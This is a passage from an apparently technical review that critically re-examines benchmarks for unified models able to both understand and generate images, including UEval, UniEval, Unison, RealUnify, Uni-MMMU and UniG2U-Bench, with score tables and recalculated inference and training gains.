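For each question, the researchers found a reference answer consisting of text and one or more images. Gemini 2.5 Pro used it to draft marking criteria, and people merged duplicates, added missing points and kept only the criteria that every reviewer accepted. The final 10,417 criteria, about ten per question, are split roughly evenly between text and images. Gemini 2.5 Pro then marks each response, and the score is the percentage of criteria it meets. The reference answers scored 92.2, so even a very good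 response may fall short of 100.

Li and colleagues tested nine unified models. They also gave the questions to two language models that can't produce images, and scored only their text.

| Model | Images | Text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 49.1 | 83.8 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Nano-Banana) | 56.4 | 75.5 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5-Instant | 52.8 | 77.7 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.9 | 73.2 | 55.1 |
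| Emu3.5 | 33.6 | 64.6 | 49.1 |
| BAGEL | 13.6 | 48.5 | 31.0 |
| Janus-Pro | 6.5 | 39.3 | 22.9 |
| Show-o2 | 8.3 | 36.9 | 22.6 |
| MMaDA | 15.9 | 12.8 | 14.4 |
| Gemma3-27B (text only) | – | 83.1 | – |
| Qwen3-32B (text only) | – | 81.2 | – |

The separate text and image scores are more informative than the overall score. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same overall score, but GPT-5-Thinking writes better explanations and Gemini produces better images. The text-only models outscored every open unified model on text by at least 16 points. Even with zero for images, Gemma3-27B would get about 42 overall, more than four of the five open unified models got for text and images combined.

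The models differ in size and training, so this doesn't show that learning to generate images made the open ones worse at writing. But a pipeline that paired Gemma3-27B with a separate image model might beat most of the unified models in the table, though Li and colleagues didn't test one.

The responses revealed failures that a single picture and caption could not. When GPT-5-Thinking explained how to draw a cartoon cat, it labelled two different pictures as step 5. In a guide to an everyday task, Gemini 2.5 Flash drew a shirt facing one way in step 1, the opposite way in step 2, and the original way again in step 3.

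Four of the open models (BAGEL, Janus-Pro, Show-o2 and MMaDA) can't produce text and images in one response, so Li and colleagues gave them each question twice, asking once for the text and once for the images. The models therefore produced the text and images without reference to each other. One criterion for a drawing guide requires each image to match the step with the same number, which these models could meet only if both runs happened to divide the task in the same way. Their scores combine results from two separate runs, although the task was designed to test both abilities together.

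UEval also tests whether reasoning helps. Li and colleagues added GPT-5-Thinking's written reasoning to other models' prompts. GPT-5-Instant and Gemini 2.5 Flash then drew the inside of the statue's crown more accurately, but BAGEL didn't improve. The evidence is mainly example pictures, and the gains don't come from the models' own inference because another model wrote the reasoning.

Li and colleagues also observe that GPT-5-Thinking outperforms GPT-5-Instant on most tasks. It leads on five of the eight, and its overall score is 1.2 points higher. It scored 6.1 points higher on text but 3.7 points lower on images, so its extra reasoning did not raise the average quality of the images.

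### Models that mark their own pictures

Any model used as a judge, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, can misread a picture. In *UniEval*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to do without a separate judge by having each unified model mark its own pictures. They wrote 1,234 prompts and 4,231 multiple-choice questions about what the pictures should show. The model draws four pictures for each prompt and then answers the questions about each one.

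Every question has five options. Four belong to the same category, such as musical instruments, and the fifth is "N/A or Unknown", for pictures that don't show any of them clearly. An answer counts as correct if it matches the prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the questions into 81 narrow categories within 13 broad ones, and the overall score is the average of the 13 broad categories' scores.

This method needs no labelled photographs or outside judge, and it produces a single number. But a wrong answer can come from either drawing the image or reading it. If the prompt asks for a violin and the model answers "guitar", it may have drawn a guitar, or drawn a violin and misread it. Suppose one model draws 90% of the details correctly and reads 60% of them correctly, while another does the reverse. If we ignore lucky guesses, both would score about 54%, although they have opposite weaknesses.

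Two mistakes can also cancel out, because the score partly measures whether a model's generation and understanding agree with each other. A model that confuses accordions with concertinas might draw a concertina when asked for an accordion and then identify the picture as an accordion. It would get full marks, even though any outside judge who knows instruments would catch the error.

Li and colleagues accept that misreadings lower the score and consider this desirable, since the score is meant to reflect both abilities. They also report that UniEval separates models about twice as well as single-ability benchmarks, measured by the spread of scores relative to their average. Some of this difference comes from multiplying the two success rates. If one model is right 90% of the time at both drawing and reading and another is right 60% of the time, their combined scores would be about 81% and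 36%, so the spread can widen even if the combined test provides no new information about the models.

When a unified model answers questions about pictures it drew, its score combines generation and understanding. An outside vision-language model can help separate the two by answering the same questions about the same pictures, which gives a generation score. Subtracting this from the unified model's own score gives an estimate of how much better or worse the unified model reads the pictures than the outside model does. The estimate depends on what the unified model draws, because clear, simple scenes are easier to read than cluttered ones.

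In a check on 300 cases from three models, UniEval's scores correlated at 0.716 with people's judgements of the pictures, compared with 0.372 for CLIPScore. Li and colleagues used an outside model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to answer the questions in this check because the unified models were weak at understanding. The result therefore supports using the questions to judge pictures, but it doesn't show that a unified model can reliably mark its own work.

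### Using one ability to guide the other

*Unison*, published at the ICML conference in 2026, was designed to measure how understanding and generation work together. Its 2,169 samples cover four dimensions: internal consistency, understanding-guided generation, generation-guided understanding, and mutual enhancement. A model's overall score is the average of the four.

In understanding-guided generation, the model receives a picture and a complicated editing instruction. It first marks the region that needs to change and then edits the picture with that region as a guide. The score is:

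score = (IoU + editing score) / 2

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how accurately the model marked the region. It is the area shared by the marked region and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. A model judge trained for the benchmark gives the editing score.

BAGEL scored 57.6 for marking the region and 78.1 for editing, an average of 67.9. This was the best result among open models, and the researchers cite it as evidence of "a clear synergistic effect". But an average of two skills doesn't measure whether marking the region first improved the editing. The combined score would be 67.9 whether BAGEL would have scored 70 for editing without that step (an inference gain of 8.1 points) or 85 (a loss of 6.9 points).

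The researchers describe the task as a comparison with direct editing, but their results table has no column for direct editing. The models' scores also don't suggest a close link between marking the region and editing it. UniWorld was the best open model at marking regions, with 63.4, but scored only 26.4 for editing. OmniGen2 scored slightly lower for marking regions, with 61.3, but higher for editing, with 42.6.

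Generation-guided understanding reverses the order. In one type of problem, the model sees a flat pattern of coloured squares and must say which colour will be on top after it folds into a cube. The model first draws the folded cube, then chooses from four answers. According to the published formula, the combined score is again the average of the answer score and the drawing score.

The numbers don't fit that formula. BAGEL's scores of 28.2 for answers and 41.6 for drawings average 34.9, but its combined score is 32.0. The researchers also say that a combined score below the average means the drawing harmed the model's answer, and a score above it means the drawing helped. Neither case would be possible if the combined score were simply the average.

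A possible explanation for this is that the answer column contains the model's accuracy without a drawing, while the combined score uses its accuracy after drawing. The table gives answer scores even for models such as Janus-Pro that have no drawing score on this task, so those answers can't have relied on a drawing. If this explanation is right, the accuracy after drawing is twice the combined score, minus the drawing score, and an inference gain can be calculated from the table. The last two columns below are calculated on that assumption.

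| Model | Answers | Drawings | Combined | Answers after drawing | Inference gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44.8 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 47.2 | +2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.2 | 46.5 | 43.9 | 41.3 | −0.9 |
| BAGEL | 28.2 | 41.6 | 32.0 | 22.4 | −5.8 |
| UniWorld | 22.8 | 32.0 | 26.9 | 21.8 | −1.0 |
| OmniGen2 | 19.7 | 41.9 | 30.9 | 19.9 | +0.2 |
| SEED-X | 13.5 | 27.4 | 20.8 | 14.2 | +0.7 |
| ILLUME+ 7B | 11.3 | 27.7 | 13.9 | 0.1 | −11.2 |

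The result for ILLUME+ makes this reading more plausible. Its combined score is almost exactly half its drawing score, as it would be if the model drew something and then failed to give a usable answer. The smaller version of ILLUME+ shows the same pattern. Drawing made little difference for most of the other models, and it seems to have made BAGEL do worse.

These problems are also hard for the models. Guessing among four options would give 25%, and without a drawing, only GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and BAGEL scored higher. Models that scored far below 25% probably gave many replies in the wrong format.

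### Before and after self-correction

Mutual enhancement tests whether a model can correct its own work. In the editing version, the model edits a picture, checks the result against the original instruction, and writes a new instruction if something is wrong. It repeats this until it finds no errors or has done five rounds. In the other version, the model starts with a picture and a caption that don't match. It has to identify the differences and change the picture to fit the caption.

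For this dimension, the researchers define a real before-and-after measure, the self-refining gain:

self-refining gain = score of the final picture − score of the first picture

Both scores come from the same model and the same request, so the editing result is an inference gain for generation. It would still need one more control, a run that only repeats the original instruction on the half-finished picture, without any checking. Repeating the instruction might fix some errors by itself, so this run would show how much the model's own criticism added.

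However, the results table lists only final scores. OmniGen2's 47.7 is the average of 45.0 for identifying mismatches and 50.3 for its final edits. The researchers describe this as a significant gain, but without a score for the first edits, readers can't tell whether the pictures got better or worse. BAGEL's final edits scored 57.7, well below its 78.1 in understanding-guided generation. That difference doesn't show that self-correction made the edits worse, because the two tasks may use different pictures and instructions.

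### Is the consistency score more than two separate skills?

Internal consistency is the dimension that seems most directly concerned with a link between the abilities. It starts with a picture and a matching caption. The model answers questions about the picture, such as how many people it contains or what colour a cup is. It also draws a new picture from the caption, and the judge answers the same questions about the drawing. The score is the share of questions on which the two sets of answers are consistent:

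score = (number of consistent answers) / (number of questions)

The benchmark gives no credit when a model makes the same mistake in both its answer and its drawing. If the picture shows five people and the model counts six and then draws six, it scores zero. This avoids the problem with UniEval's accordion, but it also makes the score essentially the share of questions on which both the answer and the drawing are right.

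That share would be fairly high even if the two abilities were unrelated. BAGEL got 96.0% of the questions and 82.5% of the drawn details right. If its mistakes in answering were unrelated to its mistakes in drawing, it would get both right on 0.960 × 0.825 = 79.2% of the questions. Its reported consistency is 80.3%.

The table repeats this calculation for three other models, using scores from Unison. The last column shows the lowest and highest consistency possible given each model's two separate scores. BAGEL's 4% of wrong answers can lower the score from 82.5 by at most 4 points.

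| Model | Answers right | Drawings right | Expected if unrelated | Reported | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 96.0 | 82.5 | 79.2 | 80.3 | 78.5–82.5 |
| TokenFlow | 93.0 | 47.1 | 43.8 | 44.5 | 40.1–47.1 |
| D-DiT | 86.5 | 65.0 | 56.2 | 58.1 | 51.5–65.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.6 | 86.3 | 85.1 | 84.7 | 84.9–86.3 |

All 15 models in the benchmark score within two points of what would be expected if the two abilities were unrelated. Fourteen score slightly above that level, which suggests a weak link between the abilities, though questions that are hard for both would produce the same effect. GPT-5.2's combined score is just below the lowest value that its separate scores for the two abilities allow. Either the benchmark counts some pairs of correct answers as inconsistent, or one of the figures is slightly wrong.

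D-DiT answers fewer questions correctly than TokenFlow but has a higher consistency score, 58.1 against 44.5. The researchers suggest that this may be because D-DiT uses one diffusion-based design for both abilities, while TokenFlow separates them. A simpler explanation is that D-DiT is better at generating images. Multiplying each model's separate scores predicts a difference of 12.4 points, close to the actual difference of 13.6. Each model's consistency score is also about a fifth of the way from the score expected if the skills were unrelated to the highest possible score, so neither model shows a clearly stronger link between the two abilities.

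They also call consistency a prerequisite for strong overall performance, because models with high consistency scores tend to have high overall scores. But some correlation is inevitable, since consistency makes up a quarter of the overall score and good drawing also raises scores on the other dimensions.

Choosing and drawing are more strongly linked in MME-Unify's riddles. SEED-LLaMA chose the right answer to 56.4% of them and drew the right thing for 46.5%. Its accuracy-plus, the share of riddles where it did both, was 37.6%, compared with the roughly 26% expected if the mistakes were unrelated. One possible reason is that the model chooses and draws in the same task, so a model that chooses "brown bear" instead of "panda" will probably draw a brown bear. Another is that some riddles are easier than others. The totals aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

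Results for each question could show whether the same gaps in knowledge affect a model's answers and its drawings. For every detail in Unison, researchers would need to know whether the model answered correctly and whether it drew the detail correctly. They could then compare BAGEL's answers with its own drawings and with those of another model, such as Show-o2, for the same captions. If BAGEL's wrong answers matched the errors in its own drawings no better than those in Show-o2's, the difficulty of the questions would explain the overlap. If they matched the errors in its own drawings much better, that would be evidence of shared gaps in knowledge. The questions would also have to be harder, since a model that answers 96% of them correctly makes very few mistakes to compare.

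## Tests that compare doing a task directly with doing it in steps

Unison defines a before-and-after measure but reports only the final scores. RealUnify, which Shi and colleagues presented at CVPR 2026, reports both the before and after scores. Each unified model attempts the tasks directly, and most also attempt them in two steps, using the output of one ability as input to the other. The stepwise score minus the direct score is close to an inference gain.

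### One task, two procedures

RealUnify has 1,000 items, 100 for each of ten task types. In six of the types, the model has to draw something, and understanding should help. In the other four, it has to answer a question about a picture, and generation should help.

| Task type | Example |
|---|---|
| World knowledge | Draw Australia's best-known egg-laying mammal (a platypus) |
| Common sense | Draw a glass jar of water shattering on the floor |
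| Mathematics | Draw enough oranges to fill 3 baskets with 2 each |
| Logic | Draw three trees whose order of height follows from two clues |
| Science | Draw an indicator solution after it meets an alkali (it turns pink) |
| Code | Work out what a short program prints, then draw that |
| Mental reconstruction | Count the birds in a picture cut into shuffled patches |
| Mental tracking | Recolour the segments of some digits in your head, then say which digits are red |
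| Attentional focusing | Read a small detail, such as the hazard numbers on a container |
| Navigation | Name a place on the shortest route between two areas of a zoo |

In direct evaluation, the model draws a picture straight from the prompt about the baskets. In the published example, it draws far too many oranges. In stepwise evaluation, the model is first told to rewrite the prompt in a simple and unambiguous form. It writes that there are six fresh oranges on a wooden table, and then draws six oranges from that sentence. Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each picture by answering yes/no questions about it.

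The bird question tests transfer in the opposite direction, from generation to understanding. In direct evaluation, the model sees the jumbled picture, the question and four possible answers, and replies with a letter. In stepwise evaluation, it first tries to put the patches back in order, then answers from the picture it has made.

Ten experts wrote the drawing prompts, and Shi and colleagues kept only those that three reviewers accepted. Some doubtful items still passed. One prompt describes a tree with eight birds on its branches and "another 6 birds" leaving. The expected picture shows two birds, but the wording implies that eight remain. One code example expects three cats, but the program as printed outputs three dogs. A model that reasons correctly is marked wrong on such items, so they are more likely to hide a gain from working in steps than to create one.

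### Writing before drawing

The table gives the average scores in both directions, ordered by the gain in drawing. A dash means there is no stepwise score. Three of the open models have none because they can't edit images.

| Model | Drawing: direct | In steps | Gain | Answering: direct | In steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 32.7 | 47.7 | +15.0 | 39.3 | 35.8 | −3.5 |
| Ovis-U1 | 31.2 | 39.3 | +8.1 | 39.0 | 29.5 | −9.5 |
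| MIO | 14.5 | 18.3 | +3.8 | 25.8 | 20.3 | −5.5 |
| UniPic2 | 37.5 | 40.5 | +3.0 | 24.0 | 23.8 | −0.2 |
| BLIP3-o | 33.0 | 36.0 | +3.0 | 37.5 | – | – |
| ILLUME+ | 29.7 | 32.3 | +2.6 | 27.8 | 27.5 | −0.3 |
| OmniGen2 | 30.3 | 32.5 | +2.2 | 32.5 | 30.8 | −1.7 |
| OneCAT | 37.5 | 39.0 | +1.5 | 31.3 | 29.3 | −2.0 |
| Show-o2 | 28.0 | 29.5 | +1.5 | 30.3 | – | – |
| UniWorld-V1 | 35.0 | 35.2 | +0.2 | 32.3 | 28.5 | −3.8 |
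| Janus-Pro | 25.0 | 25.2 | +0.2 | 25.3 | – | – |
| Nano Banana | 63.0 | – | – | 31.8 | – | – |

All eleven open models drew better after rewriting the prompt, but nine gained less than four points. Janus-Pro and UniWorld-V1 each drew only one more correct picture in 600. BAGEL, however, gained 15 points, and human graders found a rise nearly as large.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge they need but can't use it while drawing. BAGEL's results on two of the six task types fit this conclusion well. Rewriting the prompts raised its score from 46 to 74 on world knowledge and from 7 to 40 on code, and about two thirds of its total gain came from these two. On mathematics its score only rose from 23 to 26. Either BAGEL still got the sums wrong or it couldn't draw the right number of objects, and we could find out which by scoring the rewritten prompts themselves. Rewriting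 lowered OneCAT's mathematics score from 32 to 20, although its average rose.

At least BAGEL and Ovis-U1 show a real inference gain for generation here. Its connection to understanding images is less clear. As on WISE, the prompts contain only text, so the gain may not depend at all on the models' ability to interpret images.

Nano Banana scored 63.0 in direct evaluation, far above the open models. But Sun and colleagues observed that it writes out its reasoning before it draws, so its score may already reflect the step that the other models took only in stepwise evaluation.

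### Drawing before answering

On the four answering tasks, the average score fell for all eight models tested with both procedures. ILLUME+ and UniPic2 each answered one fewer question correctly out of 400, while Ovis-U1 answered 38 fewer.

Every question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. UniPic2, Janus-Pro and MIO scored about that when they answered directly, so drawing could hardly lower their scores. BAGEL scored 14 points above chance without a drawing and 11 points above it with one.

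The averages also hide a pattern. This table gives the mean score of the eight models on each task.

| Task | Direct | In steps | Models that improved | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental reconstruction | 29.1 | 32.3 | 6 | 1 |
| Mental tracking | 22.8 | 23.4 | 5 | 3 |
| Attentional focusing | 44.8 | 33.4 | 2 | 5 |
| Navigation | 29.3 | 23.6 | 1 | 7 |

Unscrambling the picture seems to have helped a little, as OmniGen2 gained 12 points on that task. Accuracy on mental tracking was at chance with or without a drawing, so we can't tell from that task whether drawing helps. Nearly all of the loss comes from the other two tasks, in which the model has to reproduce a detailed photograph or map and mark the relevant part.

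The procedure probably explains much of this loss. The prompt for the final answer has room for one image, and Shi and colleagues describe the model as answering from the intermediate picture, so it apparently no longer sees the original. If the model blurs the numbers on a container's label while highlighting it, it loses the information it needs to answer. The stepwise score thus measures how well a model answers when its own drawing replaces the original, which is a harsher test than whether an extra drawing helps. Measuring the inference gain properly would require giving the model both pictures.

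Shi and colleagues also conclude from the losses that, in direct evaluation, the models rely on their understanding and overlook the need to generate. But the direct prompt restricts the reply to a letter, so the models had no opportunity to draw, which is different from overlooking the need to.

### The same tasks with two separate models

Shi and colleagues also tried the stepwise procedure with two separate models. On the drawing tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each prompt and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 drew the picture. The pair scored 72.7, well above the best unified model.

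| Task | Nano Banana | GPT-Image-1 alone | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then GPT-Image-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 89 | 90 | 93 |
| Common sense | 86 | 87 | 86 |
| Mathematics | 34 | 31 | 43 |
| Logic | 65 | 69 | 70 |
| Science | 48 | 48 | 53 |
| Code | 56 | 48 | 91 |
| Average | 63.0 | 62.2 | 72.7 |

Most of the lead that Gemini and GPT-Image-1 together have over Nano Banana comes from the code tasks, where Gemini works out what the program prints and GPT-Image-1 only has to draw it. Without those tasks, the pair would average 69.0 and Nano Banana 64.4.

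The paper treats 72.7 as an estimate of how well a unified model could do, but the score also raises a problem for the benchmark. Shi and colleagues designed the tasks to require an interplay between understanding and generation, yet the highest score belongs to two models that exchange a sentence of text. If a new unified model scored 75, the score would not show whether the model succeeded because its two abilities share representations or because it wrote itself a good prompt and then followed it, as the pair does. A high score shows that a system can do the tasks, but to show a benefit from unification, a unified model would have to outscore a matched pair of separate models.

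The published comparison doesn't show that separate models are better either, because the two setups weren't matched. The pair's models came from different companies and worked in two explicit steps, while Nano Banana got the original prompts. Subtracting the scores gives a system gain of −9.7 points, but nobody knows what Nano Banana would score if it rewrote the prompts first.

GPT-Image-1 also may not belong on the "separate" side. The paper lists it among the specialised image models, but the introduction cites the same OpenAI announcement, of GPT-4o's image generation, as an example of a model that unifies both abilities in a single architecture. If the introduction is right, the pair consists of a vision-language model and a unified model, and training in understanding may have contributed to the drawings. The result would still show that one model can solve the problem and another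 can draw the answer, but not that an image-only model could do the drawing.

FLUX.1 Kontext, which is more clearly a specialist, scored 40.0 from the original prompts. That is higher than any open unified model scored directly, though BAGEL and UniPic2 did better in steps. Qwen-Image scored 52.2, above BAGEL's stepwise result, but researchers classify it in different ways.

On the answering tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.8 when it answered directly and 31.8 when it answered from GPT-Image-1's pictures. Its score fell from 73 to 27 on mental tracking and from 73 to 21, slightly below chance, on attentional focusing. Gemini could evidently do both tasks without those pictures. Its navigation score rose from 43 to 50, so the marked routes may have helped. Such large losses in a pair of separate models also suggest that the smaller losses of BAGEL and the others don't reflect a special failure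 to connect two abilities inside one model, since any system that has to answer from an unreliable copy will make mistakes.

### What a correct intermediate step adds

When a stepwise attempt fails, the intermediate step may have been wrong, or the model may have been unable to use it. Researchers can tell these causes apart by giving the model a correct intermediate step. Shi and colleagues show examples in which BAGEL fails with its own intermediate result and succeeds with the correct one, but they report no scores for this comparison.

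Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-MMMU*, made it a full experiment. Their benchmark, published at the ACL conference, has 885 items in eight tasks. In four of them, the model draws in order to answer:

- In the maze task, it finds the shortest route through a 6 × 6 grid and draws the maze after every move.
- In the sliding puzzle, it moves coloured tiles on a 3 × 3 board into a target pattern, and again draws every state.
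- In the jigsaw task, it draws a picture completed with each of two candidate pieces, then chooses one.
- In the geometry task, it adds helper lines to a diagram, then solves the problem. The instructions specify the lines, so the model doesn't have to find them.

The other four tasks go from text to image. In physics, chemistry and biology, the model is given a starting scene, explains what will happen and draws the outcome, such as litmus paper turning red in lemon juice. In the code task, it is given shapes described in the graphics format SVG, summarises the scene in words and draws it.

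A program can check the mazes and sliding puzzles without a model judge. It divides each picture into cells and assigns each cell a colour if enough of its pixels match (75% for mazes, 80% for puzzles). It then compares the resulting grid with the correct one. The check is strict. BAGEL produced no valid maze pictures, and 84% of the maze pictures from the strongest drawing system had at least one cell the program couldn't classify.

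The jigsaw pictures get a similarity score instead, which makes it easier for a model to score well without solving the puzzle. OmniGen2 copied the incomplete panel every time, yet it scored 70.3, above BAGEL's 56.0, probably because three quarters of the copied panel is already correct.

GPT-4.1 calling OpenAI's image model had the best overall average, 44.1. Zou and colleagues list this pair as a unified model, but Shi and colleagues used a very similar pair as their example of specialists working together, which they treat as the alternative to a unified model.

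The pair is convenient for an experiment, though, because each model can also work alone. The table compares three conditions. In the one without an intermediate step, GPT-4.1 answers alone on the first six rows and the image model draws alone on the last three.

| Task | No intermediate step | Own step | Correct step supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 78.0 | 80.0 | 98.0 |
| Maze, whole route | 9.4 | 18.1 | 24.8 |
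| Maze, single moves | 56.1 | 49.0 | 68.1 |
| Sliding puzzle, whole solution | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Sliding puzzle, single moves | 24.0 | 25.6 | 34.7 |
| Geometry | 16.4 | 17.1 | 27.8 |
| Science pictures | 55.4 | 61.8 | 84.0 |
| Code pictures, shapes and colours | 81.5 | 83.6 | 83.7 |
| Code pictures, positions | 66.2 | 68.6 | 72.6 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that even imperfect intermediate steps help. The second column is higher than the first in seven of the nine rows, but most of the differences are tiny. In geometry, the increase is one problem out of 140. The largest gain in answering is on whole maze routes, where the score almost doubled, but the share of correct single moves fell by 7 points. Most of the maze pictures were also invalid, so they seem unlikely to have guided the model.

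A more likely explanation is that drawing the maze after every move makes GPT-4.1 plan one move at a time, which may help whatever the pictures look like. A run in which GPT-4.1 instead describes the position in words after each move would separate the effect of planning this way from the effect of the pictures.

Supplying a correct step helps in every row, sometimes by a lot. It raises the jigsaw score to 98.0, so GPT-4.1 can nearly always tell which piece fits when it sees both pieces correctly in place. This is good evidence that pictures can help a model answer, but it does little to show the value of image generation, since a short program could paste a piece into a corner without error.

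A correct step can also give the answer away. The correct maze pictures show the blue marker moving along the route, so the solver only has to read the moves off them. Even with these pictures, the pair got fewer than a quarter of the routes entirely right. Its score on whole sliding puzzles was 3.6 with correct pictures, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39.3% of them without any pictures. Most of the failures remained when the pictures were perfect, which suggests that generation is not the main bottleneck for these two tasks, although Zou and colleagues, who ran the experiment, see it as the main bottleneck in current models.

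In science, the supplied step is a written explanation of the outcome. Images score 22 points higher with this explanation than with the model's own, and the remaining 16 points are presumably lost because the model draws the outcome incorrectly. Like the rewritten prompts for WISE, the correct explanation specifies what the image model should draw.

This experiment did not include any of the open unified models. In the main results, all four scored close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two pieces in the jigsaw task. BAGEL scored 48.0, and Qwen-Image-Edit, which Uni-MMMU counts as unified, scored 43.3. Zou and colleagues report a link between the quality of the jigsaw pictures and the accuracy of the answers, but Qwen-Image-Edit had the lowest accuracy even though its pictures were second-best.

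### Small gains when a drawing accompanies the reasoning

*ROVER* (Liang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) got a different result from RealUnify. The benchmark has 1,312 tasks, of which 404 require a text answer. Five unified models did these 404 tasks twice, once reasoning only in words and once also drawing pictures. All five scored higher when they drew pictures, with gains from 0.6 points (GPT-5) to 2.8 points (Nano Banana). BAGEL, which lost 3.5 points in RealUnify, gained 1.7 here.

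The gains are small: Nano Banana's 2.8 points amount to about eleven questions, and GPT-5's gain is two or three questions. They were largest on visual perception, which includes jigsaws and questions about several views of a scene, where Nano Banana rose from 43.7 to 50.0. Results on logic and mathematics were mixed, and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 32.6 to 30.4. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the difference between their results doesn't have a single cause, but it is consistent with drawings doing little harm when they are added to the reasoning and more when they replace the original picture.

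Liang and colleagues then gave the drawings to a separate vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its score rose by 3.5 points on physical prediction and 3.8 on visual perception, but fell by 1.4 on logic. Both gains were at least as large as those of most models that used their own drawings. Drawings that help one model apparently help others too, so the gain from drawing at inference doesn't require a single model that can both generate and understand images.

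In most of the 908 image tasks, the model has to interpret an input image as well as a prompt, unlike in RealUnify's drawing tasks. BAGEL's score for showing the right outcome rose from 40.5 to 52.7 when it reasoned in text first. This is better evidence that understanding guides generation, because the model could use the input image in its reasoning. On logic and mathematics, however, the score fell from 27.1 to 20.8.

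The paper also claims that strong single-purpose models can't match this kind of reasoning even when combined, but this doesn't hold in general, because RealUnify's stronger pair beat every unified model in that benchmark. The paper's evidence comes from one pair connected in one way, with GPT-4o refining the prompts for FLUX.1 Kontext. Refinement made the pair's pictures less consistent with the originals, while written reasoning improved BAGEL's consistency by 20.7%. A refiner that rewrites an editing instruction without accounting for the rest of the scene could easily cause that drop.

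### One developer's claim of "genuine synergy"

Developers have begun to cite these benchmarks as evidence for their own designs. *SenseNova-U1* (2026), a technical report from May, presents two unified models and tests them on RealUnify and on the four answering tasks of Uni-MMMU. It cites the RealUnify scores as evidence that the models achieve "genuine synergy" rather than merely combining two abilities in one system.

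| Test | SenseNova-U1, 8B | SenseNova-U1, A3B | BAGEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealUnify, drawing | 55.7 | 52.8 | 47.7 |
| RealUnify, answering | 47.5 | 47.0 | 35.8 |
| RealUnify, overall | 52.4 | 50.5 | 42.9 |
| Uni-MMMU, answering tasks | 35.0 | 32.6 | 20.5 |

This reading has some support. Both SenseNova models beat BAGEL's RealUnify scores in the table, which are stepwise scores. For the answering tasks, the SenseNova models drew and answered within one continuous response, which is close to what people hope unified models will do. The 8B model scored 63 on mental tracking, while none of the eight models that Shi and colleagues tested in steps scored above 26. On Uni-MMMU it solved 28.6% of the mazes, more than GPT-4.1 did even with correct pictures. Its drawings were probably less damaging than those in the Gemini pair.

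The SenseNova-U1 report doesn't include the 8B model's score without drawing, so the model's 47.5% on RealUnify may reflect good image understanding rather than any help from the drawings. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73 on mental tracking and 54.8 across the answering tasks without drawing. On the four Uni-MMMU tasks, it averaged 42.9, also without drawing, compared with 35.0 for the 8B model. SenseNova-U1 may be a much smaller model, so the comparison is uneven, but it shows that a model can reach scores at this level without drawing.

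The drawing scores have the same gap. *SenseNova-U1* reports them for ordinary text-to-image generation, with no second score to show what rewriting the prompt adds. The tables also leave out the understanding-only model that SenseNova-U1 was developed from, which Wen and colleagues would use as the reference.

SenseNova-U1 divides its parameters between understanding and generation in much the same way as BAGEL. This design makes it possible for the two abilities to interact, but *TorchUMM* (2026) concludes from a case study of three models on UEval that how closely a model unifies the two abilities is not a reliable guide to its capability.

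The same report gives better evidence on WISE, where written reasoning raised the 8B model's score from 0.69 to 0.78. On RISEBench, a test of image editing that requires reasoning, it raised the 8B model's score from 23.9 to 26.9 and the A3B model's from 25.3 to 30.0. These gains come from reasoning at inference time, and they support the claim that reasoning in text improves SenseNova-U1's pictures.

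Dong and colleagues tested whether generating an image helps a model solve geometry problems. They found that the 8B model scored lower when it drew its own helper lines than when it solved the problems directly.

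## Tests that compare a unified model with an understanding-only model

Shi and colleagues compared direct and stepwise answers from a model that had already learned to generate images, so their comparison can't show whether learning to do so made the model better or worse at understanding images. To test this, researchers need to compare the model with a version that never learned to generate images, or the closest equivalent. UniG2U-Bench, which Wen and colleagues released in March 2026, makes this comparison for 21 unified models.

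### One benchmark, two references

The benchmark has 3,000 items in 30 subtasks, most of them from existing datasets. Only the answers count towards the score.

| Category | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1,263 | Name the logo hidden in a landscape |
| Puzzles and games | 537 | Find the way through a maze |
| Spatial intelligence | 500 | Say how the camera moved between two photographs |
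| Real-world applications | 200 | Find a route on a street map |
| Geometry | 200 | Find an angle in a solid figure |
| Physics | 200 | Work out the path of a light beam |
| Charts and tables | 100 | Read a value off a chart |

The overall score is an average over all the items, so perception accounts for 42% of it.

Each unified model answers directly. Models that can edit images also use generate-then-answer, in which they draw a picture and then answer with both the original and the drawing in view. Wen and colleagues compare the direct score with that of a base model that only understands images:

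gain from unified training = direct score − base model's score

This approximates a training gain. For the gain from drawing first, the paper gives two formulas under the same symbol:

gain from drawing, version 1 = score after drawing − direct score

gain from drawing, version 2 = score after drawing − base model's score

Version 1 is an inference gain. Version 2 adds the inference gain to the gain from unified training, so it can be negative even when drawing helps. The results tables use version 2, except for one MIO row in the detailed results, which uses version 1. The table below separates the two effects for the seven models with both scores in the main results.

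| Model | Base | Direct | After drawing | Gain from unified training | Gain from drawing (version 1) | Gain from drawing (version 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 33.35 | 35.84 | 36.10 | +2.49 | +0.26 | +2.75 |
| OmniGen2 | 34.45 | 31.99 | 31.87 | −2.46 | −0.12 | −2.58 |
| MIO | 23.73 | 20.70 | 19.00 | −3.03 | −1.70 | −4.73 |
| OneCAT | 34.45 | 31.15 | 28.80 | −3.30 | −2.35 | −5.65 |
| ILLUME+ | 33.35 | 29.54 | 27.13 | −3.81 | −2.41 | −6.22 |
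| Show-o2 | 33.35 | 31.59 | 26.59 | −1.76 | −5.00 | −6.76 |
| Ovis-U1 | 32.39 | 32.15 | 24.19 | −0.24 | −7.96 | −8.20 |

The distinction matters because unified models can fall behind their base models at different stages. Nearly all of OmniGen2's deficit was present before it generated an image, while Ovis-U1 almost matched its base model until it generated one.

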